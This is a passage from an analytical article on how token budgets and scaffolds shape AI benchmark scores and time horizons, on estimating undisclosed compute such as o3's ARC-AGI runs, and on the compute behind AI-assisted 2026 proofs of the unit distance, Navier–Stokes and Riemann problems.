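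| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

Reach and reliability account for most of the progress between generations. Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five, and efficiency on four, with a large efficiency gain in security. The efficiency comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer models because they also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. On the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model could solve, the newer models used about 60% fewer tokens. The FrontierMath figures are rough because they come from only 12 problems.

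If newer models were only more efficient, their curves would keep the same shape and shift left. An older model could then match a newer one with a larger budget, and a test at any fixed budget would rank the models correctly. But if newer models also have greater reach, some of their scores may be almost impossible for an older model at any budget. On the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in budget once they had begun to succeed. A low cap on those benchmarks therefore hides more of a newer model's ability than an older one's, which makes progress look slower than it is. The other three benchmarks showed no clear trend.

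A better average score can also hide worse results on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. A company that replaces its model because of a better average could get worse results on some of its own tasks.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI then looked at what decides how many tokens a task needs. It took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own security tasks, found the cheapest successful run by any model on each, and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly a power law:

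tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between five and ten times the tokens. Under a fixed cap, models get a full attempt at the short tasks but run out of tokens on the longest ones. The Last Ones, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, was not finished by any model with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester with a 10-million-token cap would have recorded a failure for every model.

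The power law describes only successful runs, and individual tasks vary widely around it. AISI's round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and billions for a week's work also don't fit its own exponent. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of at most 1.0 would raise the total from thousands to tens of millions at most. Very long work may need more tokens than the fitted line predicts. On MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

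### What a cap does to the time horizon

Time horizons depend directly on how models do on long tasks, so a cap affects them strongly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR. They time skilled people on each task, run the model on it several times, and fit an S-shaped curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

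p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve crosses 80% at h/4^(1/β), which is the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The formula has no term for the budget, which affects h only through the successes and failures used to fit the curve.

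When AISI refitted its 80% security horizons with a cap of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, the horizon at the frontier rose sevenfold, from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. In a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex on security tasks also rose, from 3.1 hours to 10.5, when the budget went from 2 million tokens to 10 million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

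AISI raised its token cap twentyfold, which by its own power law should be enough for tasks at least twenty times as long. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so models must also have failed on long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens.

The token cap also changes how fast progress appears to be. For models from the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. If the horizon doubled every four months under the low cap, a trend 60% steeper would double it every two and a half months. A forecaster using the same models and tasks could therefore estimate either 8-fold or 28-fold growth over a year, depending on the cap.

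The exact sizes of the gains are much less certain than their direction. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the longest task took 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task tested. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few of those had timings from real people. AISI wrote that without the 2.5-million cap, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. It kept the cap so that it could continue comparing models, and acknowledged that this understated what they could do. The later 50-million figures come from a fit with a penalty term that keeps the estimates finite when a model solves nearly everything, so they may partly reflect the penalty.

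The 2-hour figure is also odd, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million cap. Either failures on shorter tasks lowered the fitted curve, or the fitted trend lags behind the newest models. The budget clearly changes the horizon by a large factor, but sevenfold is only a rough estimate.

A sevenfold increase in horizon can also represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 models, and estimated from the data how difficulty grows with the time a task takes a human. Difficulty hardly grew between 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours,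 though both are tenfold. The rise from 2 hours to 14 is outside the 2-to-30-minute range, so it would be a real increase in difficulty if security tasks follow the same pattern, which nobody has shown.

### How METR sets its budgets

Kwa and colleagues at METR gave models enough tokens for the success rate to level off, rather than holding them all to one low cap. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's current procedure, which runs each task six times up to a token and time limit and then checks whether the budget was sufficient. METR's horizon is therefore meant to show what a model can do when tokens are no longer the constraint, while AISI's regular security horizon shows what it can do with 2.5 million tokens. Putting the two on one chart as if they measured the same thing would be misleading, even apart from the different tasks and the choice of 50% or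 80% success.

METR's approach works only if scores level off. METR notes that a score "at the plateau" has no clear meaning when the curve never flattens. In March 2026, AISI read METR's results as a sign that large budgets stop helping on some software tasks, which fits the nearly flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro but not the rising one on TerminalBench. If a model is still improving at METR's budget limit, its published time horizon is a lower bound.

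The other uncertainties in METR's figures are also large. In its January revision, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% range from 170 to 729. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more had measured human times. Changing the set of tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. By May, METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

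Kwa and colleagues argue that the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's estimate in the same direction. This is a good argument about errors in the choice of tasks, but it doesn't apply to budgets, because a limit that is too low reduces the newest models' estimates most and so flattens the trend.

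## How can an outsider estimate compute that was not reported?

Testers such as AISI publish their token limits. Developers announcing a record score often don't, so outsiders have to estimate the compute from clues such as the number of attempts, the running time or a price list. Four methods are common. OpenAI's December 2024 run of its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles is a good test of them because enough figures became public to check the estimates.

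Tokens, money and computation are different things to estimate. Converting tokens to money takes a price, and converting them to computation takes the size of the model. By the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each active parameter, meaning each of the model's internal numbers that it uses for that token:

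operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 10^19 operations to generate 57 million tokens. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, so most outside estimates are in tokens or dollars rather than operations.

### Four methods

The most direct method is to multiply tokens by price, but the price depends on the type of token. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million tokens of input, $40 per million of output, and $0.40 per million of cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier step. An agent that uses 9 million tokens of cached input, 800,000 of new input and 200,000 of output would cost $3.60 + $6.40 + $8.00 = $18. Someone who knew only the total of 10 million tokens and priced them all as output would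 estimate $400.

A list price normally includes the developer's profit, so it overstates what the run cost the developer, unless the company is selling below cost to win customers.

If the developer gives the number of attempts and shows a few of them, an outsider can estimate the total amount of text generated by multiplying that number by the average length of the attempts shown. The estimate will be too high if many attempts stopped early or those shown are unusually long, and too low if the developer left the model's hidden reasoning out of the text it shows.

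For teams of agents, the usual clues are the number of agents and the hours they worked. Multiplying these by a typical output speed gives an estimate of the tokens they wrote. Fifty agents writing 60 tokens a second for ten hours would produce 108 million tokens. The actual output is probably lower, because agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to finish. The estimate also leaves out everything the agents read, so it is too low as a measure of total token use.

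When the model isn't on sale, an outsider has to use the price of a similar product instead. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low by a large factor, depending on which product the estimator considers similar.

All four methods cover only the run that the developer described. They leave out discarded runs, trials used to tune the scaffold, and unpublished attempts on other problems. If a team ran its system five times and reported only the best result, it used about five times the estimated compute. So even an estimate that is too high for the published run can be too low for the whole project.

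### o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can handle tasks unlike those it has seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but the scores of OpenAI's GPT models rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024.

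On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3. ARC Prize, Chollet's nonprofit, had tested it in advance and published the results in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of compute. On 100 semi-private puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much compute. On 400 public puzzles, it scored 82.8% at the lower level and 91.5% at the higher. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which were separate from the test puzzles but were the same kind of task. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

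At first ARC Prize gave no cost for the larger runs, because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. It gave $6,677 for the smaller run on the public puzzles, which Willison multiplied by 172 to get a rough figure of $1.15 million for the larger one. But the ratio of about 172 fits only the semi-private puzzles. The published token counts suggest a cost about half as high, because the larger public run used 9.5 billion tokens, 86 times the smaller run's 111 million.

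On those 100 puzzles, the larger run used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million (about 43 million words) per puzzle. Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at Oxford, calculated that this amounts to 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, each about 137 pages long, which together are nearly as long as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

The price per token is harder to determine. Dividing $6,677 by 111 million tokens gives $60 per million, the output price of o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. At that price, the 57 million tokens per puzzle cost about $3,400. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1. One row of its table still uses this price, listing $66,772 for the same 111 million tokens, or $600 per million, which raises the cost per puzzle to about $34,000. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to the $80 per million that OpenAI charged for o3-pro.

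| Price borrowed from | Per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 samples | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro (March 2025) | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro (December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The o3 run had not changed when news reports said that its estimated cost had risen from about $3,000 to $30,000 per puzzle. Dataconomy reported that Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, told TechCrunch that o1-pro was the closer comparison because of how much compute o3 had used on the test.

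Applying o1-pro's price may have charged for the repeated attempts twice. OpenAI sold o1-pro as a version of o1 that puts more compute into each answer. If OpenAI doesn't bill some of that extra work as tokens, the higher price per token has to cover it. But the count of 57 million tokens already included all 1,024 attempts. The same doubt applies to o3-pro's price, though it matters less because that price is much lower. None of the three prices is the tested model's true price, because OpenAI never sold that model.

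The choice of price also affected eligibility for ARC Prize's public leaderboard, which had a $10,000 limit. The 6-sample run on the semi-private puzzles qualified for first place because it cost about $2,000 at o1's price. It would have cost $20,100 at o1-pro's price. Because one row still uses the old price, the public puzzles also look about six times as expensive as the semi-private ones in the 6-sample runs, though each public puzzle used fewer tokens.

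ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* footnotes other costs estimated this way, from the prices of o1-pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This is reasonable when there is nothing better, as long as readers know that the price comes from another model. A token count is safer to quote because it doesn't change when a company changes its prices.

### Testing the other methods on the same run

Suppose ARC Prize had published token counts only for its runs with 6 attempts per puzzle, and an outsider had to estimate the counts for the runs with 1,024. On the semi-private puzzles, an attempt in the smaller run took about 56,000 tokens. Multiplying by 1,024 gives 57 million tokens per puzzle, which is almost exactly right. On the public puzzles, the same method gives 47 million, twice the true figure of 24 million, because attempts in the larger run were only half as long, for reasons ARC Prize does not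 give.

Estimates based on time are less accurate. In the larger run, the semi-private puzzles took 13.8 minutes each on average. If all 1,024 attempts at a puzzle ran at once, each produced about 67 tokens a second, a believable speed for a large model. In the smaller run, attempts were the same length but a puzzle took only 1.3 minutes, which implies more than 700 tokens a second. Making fewer attempts is unlikely to have made the model ten times faster. OpenAI may have run the 1,024 attempts in batches, split each attempt into parallel parts, or measured time differently in the two runs. An outsider who assumed 67 tokens a second would have estimated about 31,000 tokens per puzzle for the smaller run, which actually used 335,000.

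An estimate based on running time can therefore be off by a factor of ten, even when the running time and number of attempts are public. An estimate based on the number and length of attempts was more accurate here, but it requires a sample of attempts on the same puzzles with the same settings.

### The o3 that went on sale

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported a retest on the same semi-private set. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. These settings control how long the model reasons, so "low" here is unrelated to the 6-sample run, which ARC Prize also called "low compute". The 53% is slightly harsh because the testers marked as wrong the seven answers out of 100 that the model did not return at medium effort.

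At high effort, the model answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize kept this figure off its leaderboard because the puzzles that came back first tended to be easier. With about 30 correct answers, the score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on the 63 unanswered puzzles. Wrong answers also tended to use more tokens than right ones, so anyone who estimates the length of attempts from published successes will probably underestimate the compute.

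OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the model it released was different from the one tested in December, so the drop from 87.5% to 53% doesn't mean that the December result was false. The released model could not use as much compute per task. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, added the ability to read images, and not trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles. It was also smaller, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. With all these changes, nobody can tell from the two scores how much of the drop came from less compute and how much from the missing training. Customers could not buy the model that had scored 87.5%, and the one released under the same name scored far lower at the settings that worked reliably.

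### Two readings of the same result

Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's report, called o3 a genuine breakthrough. Chollet thought earlier language models mostly retrieved and applied patterns learned in training, while o3 could combine them into a new procedure for a new puzzle. Chollet suggested that o3 did this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, with a second model evaluating them, but could only speculate about the details. Chollet mainly argued that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to o3's scores. Chollet did not consider o3 to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), since it still failed some very easy puzzles, and noted that a person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

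Ord was less impressed, mainly because of the cost. Ord's 10-year-old child could solve these puzzles in about four minutes, while o3 had written an encyclopaedia's worth of text for each. On a chart of score against cost, o3 at first appeared to beat o1's trend. When its cost was recalculated using o1-pro's price, it was barely above that trend, and Ord thought training on ARC-AGI puzzles could easily explain the remaining gap. Ord found the much smaller o3-mini more impressive, because it used about a thousandth of the compute and clearly beat the trend.

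The argument from the trend has since lost most of its support because it depended on the price of $600 per million tokens. The current estimate is $80, which moves o3 most of the way back to its original position on the chart. The argument from the amount of text doesn't depend on price, so it still holds.

The 6-sample score is the best evidence for Chollet's side. Going from 6 samples to 1,024 added 11.8 points for about 170 times the tokens, or roughly 5 points per tenfold increase. The first 75.7 points came from six attempts per puzzle, so massive repetition can't explain most of the score. Six attempts still amounted to about 250,000 words per puzzle, which is a lot of computation. ARC Prize also reported that a combination of many low-compute contest entries could score 81% on another private set of these puzzles. Low-compute methods built for the benchmark could therefore do about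 as well as o3 did with six samples, which weakens the case that a high score shows general adaptability.

Both readings seem partly right. OpenAI's reasoning models had become much better at this kind of puzzle, and the last 12 points were extremely expensive. We still don't know how much the training on ARC-AGI puzzles contributed, which OpenAI could have measured by testing a version of the same model without that training.

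Chollet made two predictions that can be checked. He predicted that costs would fall quickly, and that o3 might score below 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, then still in preparation, even at high compute. The released o3 scored under 3% on it at low and medium effort, though that does not test the original model.

### Scores and costs in late 2026

The cost of solving the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, has fallen sharply. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists a Chinese model from July 2026 at 89.0% for two cents per puzzle. That is slightly better than o3's best score, at less than a hundred-thousandth of the cost, even if o3's tokens are priced at o1's rate. Part of the improvement may come from familiarity, since developers have had years to train on the public puzzles. Ten releases since June 2026 tie at 98.5% on ARC Prize's results page, so the benchmark no longer separates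 the leading models.

ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for about another year. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A system the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 per task. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%, while DeepSeek's July model scored 61.4% at four cents per task. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in that year's ARC-AGI-2 contest was 91.25%, up from 24.03% the year before. Contest entries have to run offline with very little compute, so this progress did not depend on large budgets.

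ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. According to R&D World, the best early score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 for the whole test and 99.9% at $18,817.

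The difference came from the scaffold. The standard version gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The other version uses OpenAI's own tools, which carry the model's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and condense long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported the effect of the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

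Many readers saw GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard scaffold. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% on that scaffold against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months. The choice of scaffold also changes which company is ahead. In the December results that Faisal describes, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's tools but 70.3% on the standard scaffold, where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

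These runs are still expensive compared with people. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay people at those rates to complete more than 1,000 games.

The costs also show that guessing compute from the name of a setting is risky. With OpenAI's tools, the cost of GPT-6 Astra's six runs fell with each increase in reasoning effort, from $23,457 with reasoning turned off to $17,332 at maximum effort. This is probably because a model that thinks longer before each move needs fewer moves.

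## What do AI proofs of famous problems show when the compute is only partly known?

ARC Prize published enough about o3 for outsiders to argue over its cost, but outsiders have less information about three famous mathematical results of 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that had stood for nearly 80 years. In September, a large team of OpenAI agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude.

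All three proofs are correct, however much compute they used. The missing figures make it harder to infer whether anyone outside the company could have done the same, how often such attempts succeed, and how many other problems AI systems could solve.

| | Unit distance (May) | Navier–Stokes (September) | Riemann hypothesis (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what found the proof | One internal OpenAI model | About 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model | Alpöge with internal Claude models |
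| Compute disclosed | A plot of success rate against compute, from later reruns | About 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for the whole effort | None |
| Problems tried | "A collection" | Six Millennium problems and an unstated number of others | One, which AI systems had already failed to solve at least twice |
| Who or what checked it | Outside mathematicians | The proof checker Lean | Lean and several independent checkers |

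### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs in the grid grows only slightly faster than in the row. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than the grid.

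OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. This exponent gain is small, but it does not shrink as n grows, so for large enough n the new arrangements have more pairs than the grid by any factor you choose. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

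OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no special training in mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. The company had tested it on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not say how many. Erdős posed hundreds of problems, so the collection could have contained ten or several hundred. The announcement also gives no success rate for the collection.

After confirming the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of test-time compute and published a plot of their success rate. Few announcements include such a plot, which helps show whether the proof was a fluke. The accompanying text gives no numbers for either axis, and no tokens, hours or dollars for the run that found the proof. A reader can calculate the tokens or dollars used per success if the compute axis is in those units, but relative units show only how quickly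 success rises with compute. OpenAI released only an abridged version of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't estimate the compute from its length.

The reruns also cover only a problem that OpenAI already knew its model could solve. Success in half of them would be strong evidence that the model could solve the unit distance problem reliably, but it might still have had no chance on the rest of the collection. To assess that, a reader would need the same plot for every problem OpenAI tried, including the ones with a success rate of zero.

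### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Six of the seven were still open at the start of September 2026.

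OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives much more detail than the company's May announcement. On 1 September OpenAI started groups of agents on all six open Millennium problems and "a few other high-impact problems", along with some easier ones. The agents, which ran on a model still in training, could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups received different versions of each question. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, while others looked for a singularity.

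One of the easier problems was the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a flow. Nearly 100 agents found a singularity there in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Its staff used Codex, the company's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They switched to a newer version of the model partway through. The group that succeeded had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

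The agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes total would be about 41 tokens a second per agent, which is a believable speed. Both totals leave out the text the agents read.

People have often put the cost at about $15 million. The earliest source seems to be *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), a weblog post from the evening of the announcement. Willison multiplied 300 billion output tokens by GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million, but said that nobody outside OpenAI knew what the internal model cost to run. The figure also covers every problem that OpenAI tried. At the same price, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

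Binder's later estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), is lower still, at 6.5 × 10^23 operations and about $2.7 million, or roughly $21 per million output tokens. Willison's $15 million figure is higher because it includes 2.3 times as many tokens and uses a price per token 2.4 times as high. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported only that OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on compute, which fits all of these estimates.

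OpenAI's list of other problems is useful, but it doesn't give a reliable success rate. The agents solved one of six Millennium problems, but OpenAI took agents off the other five early, once Navier–Stokes looked promising. Those short attempts are weak evidence of what the same system could do with 130 billion tokens on each problem. OpenAI also didn't say how many of the easier problems its agents tried, or how many besides Euler they solved.

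### How much the system started with

The 88 hours began from a favorable position. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year, according to Willison. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily, and found a singularity for the Euler equations with an outside force acting on the fluid. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumors that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It later connected the rumors with Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had the Euler result rather than one for Navier–Stokes.

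OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. For instance, its own Euler result needs no outside force. But OpenAI could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Scientific American reported that the Navier–Stokes proof also used an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed earlier.

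This affects what the 88 hours measure, but it doesn't make the proof less correct, and most human proofs build on earlier work too. OpenAI's system had a published method to build on, and its operators had a reason to think these problems could now be solved. OpenAI's mathematicians also directed the agents as they worked, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. A team that gave the same system an open problem with no promising method should not expect an answer in four days.

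The exact version of the problem also matters. In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest in motion. The Clay Institute's official wording allows such a force, so the proof settles the prize problem as written, and a headline that says "AI solves Navier–Stokes" is accurate in that sense. The version that many experts cared about most, with no outside force, is still open, and Scientific American reports that it is unclear whether the method could work there.

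### The Riemann hypothesis

The 1859 Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that encodes where the prime numbers lie. If it is true, a simple formula gives a very close estimate of the number of primes up to any given size. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers confirmed that Alpöge's code compiled and used two separate tools to compare its final theorem with Mathlib's statement. They then ran the whole proof through several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming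 languages. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

Checking the proof took far less effort than finding it. Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors. One independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check the full proof.

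Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic has published how much compute the proof took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out this omission and notes that Alpöge works at a company with enormous computing resources. The claim in the title is plausible, but it can't be tested without public compute figures.

The length of the code gives only a very low minimum for the compute used. If Claude wrote all 17 million lines at about ten tokens each, the finished text comes to 170 million tokens, which would cost about $7,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price. The true total must be far higher, because it includes the reasoning, the failed approaches and the discarded drafts, but the length of the proof doesn't show whether it is ten times the minimum or ten thousand times. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't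 Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge expects most of the material to prove unnecessary. The article also says that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and that the figure of 250,000 in Alpöge's announcement was a joke.

More is known about the human contribution. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the proof needed extensive guidance over months from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it alone.

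Alpöge's own account gives Claude a larger role. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of the announcement, in which Alpöge describes choosing the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and guiding the work to the right analogous situation. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude suggested one of the argument's central choices, the length of a chain of constructions that it depends on. The announcement's timeline runs for about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, and Mowshowitz reads it as opening with a result from OpenAI.

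These accounts agree that Alpöge's direction mattered early on, but they don't establish whether Claude could have managed without it, because nobody has published a run in which it tried the same approach alone. The closest comparison is from August, when Anthropic reported that Claude had been asked to resolve the hypothesis and had failed, but had produced a new related result along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called this a major advance on the distribution of primes, though no progress on the hypothesis itself. The guidance, the available ideas and probably the model and the compute all changed between August and November, so the August failure can't show which change made the difference.

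### How many problems did they try?

The pass@k arithmetic for repeated attempts at one task also applies to single attempts at many problems. If a developer's system tries 100 open problems and has a 2% chance of solving each, the developer has an 87% chance of getting at least one proof to announce. Readers who see only the announcement may conclude that the system can solve problems of this kind, even though it fails at about 98% of them.

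| Problems tried | Chance of at least one success, at 2% each | Success rate if exactly one is solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 100% |
| 6 | 11% | 17% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the problems are equally hard and the attempts are independent. In practice, a model might be almost certain to solve two of the 100 problems and have no chance at the other 98. The announcement would look the same in either case, although reruns like OpenAI's would show that the solved problem was easy for the model.

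The unit distance result is the most exposed to this selection effect because we don't know how many problems were tried. Luck is a somewhat less likely explanation because the unit distance problem is one of the best known in its field, and a lucky success from a large collection would more often be on an obscure problem. For example, if only five of 100 problems were well known enough to make the news, a developer with a 2% chance of solving each of the 100 would solve at least one of those five only about 10% of the time.

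Selection explains less of the Navier–Stokes result. The Clay Institute drew up its list of Millennium problems in 2000, so OpenAI could not have tailored it to its model's strengths. A system with a 2% chance of solving each of the six open problems would have an 11% chance of solving at least one. Including other problems in the same effort made it more likely that OpenAI would have something to announce, but few of them would have caused as much excitement as a Millennium problem.

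The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even stronger evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, argued this in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that after earlier results, people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge people had most often named in advance as a warning sign. It also didn't look easy, since forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035 just before one appeared.

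A hypothetical example shows why naming a problem in advance matters so much. Suppose a weak system can solve 2% of famous problems and a strong one can solve 30%. If a developer tries 100 problems and reports at least one success, you learn almost nothing about which system it has, because the weak one would succeed at least once 87% of the time and the strong one almost always. If the developer instead tries a single problem named beforehand, the strong system is 15 times as likely as the weak one to solve it.

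Repeated attempts weaken this evidence somewhat. Claude failed at the Riemann hypothesis in August, and OpenAI's agents must also have tried it in September, because it is one of the Millennium problems. There may have been other, unreported attempts. With five independent attempts, the weak system would succeed about 10% of the time and the strong one 83%, so a success would favour the strong system by a factor of about nine instead of 15. Alpöge also pursued the proof after seeing a promising approach, so the timing was not random even though the target was. Even with these modest discounts, the Riemann proof is much harder to explain by selection than the unit distance result. But it is a single success with a great deal of expert help, and nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

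### A denominator from outside the companies

When developers don't report which problems their AI systems tried, one can instead count how many the systems solved from a list compiled without the developers' input. Binder ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them, and found that AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, had resolved 32 of the top 100 and 95 of the top 300 since May 2026. From 1975 to 2025, mathematicians resolved about 1% of such problems a year.

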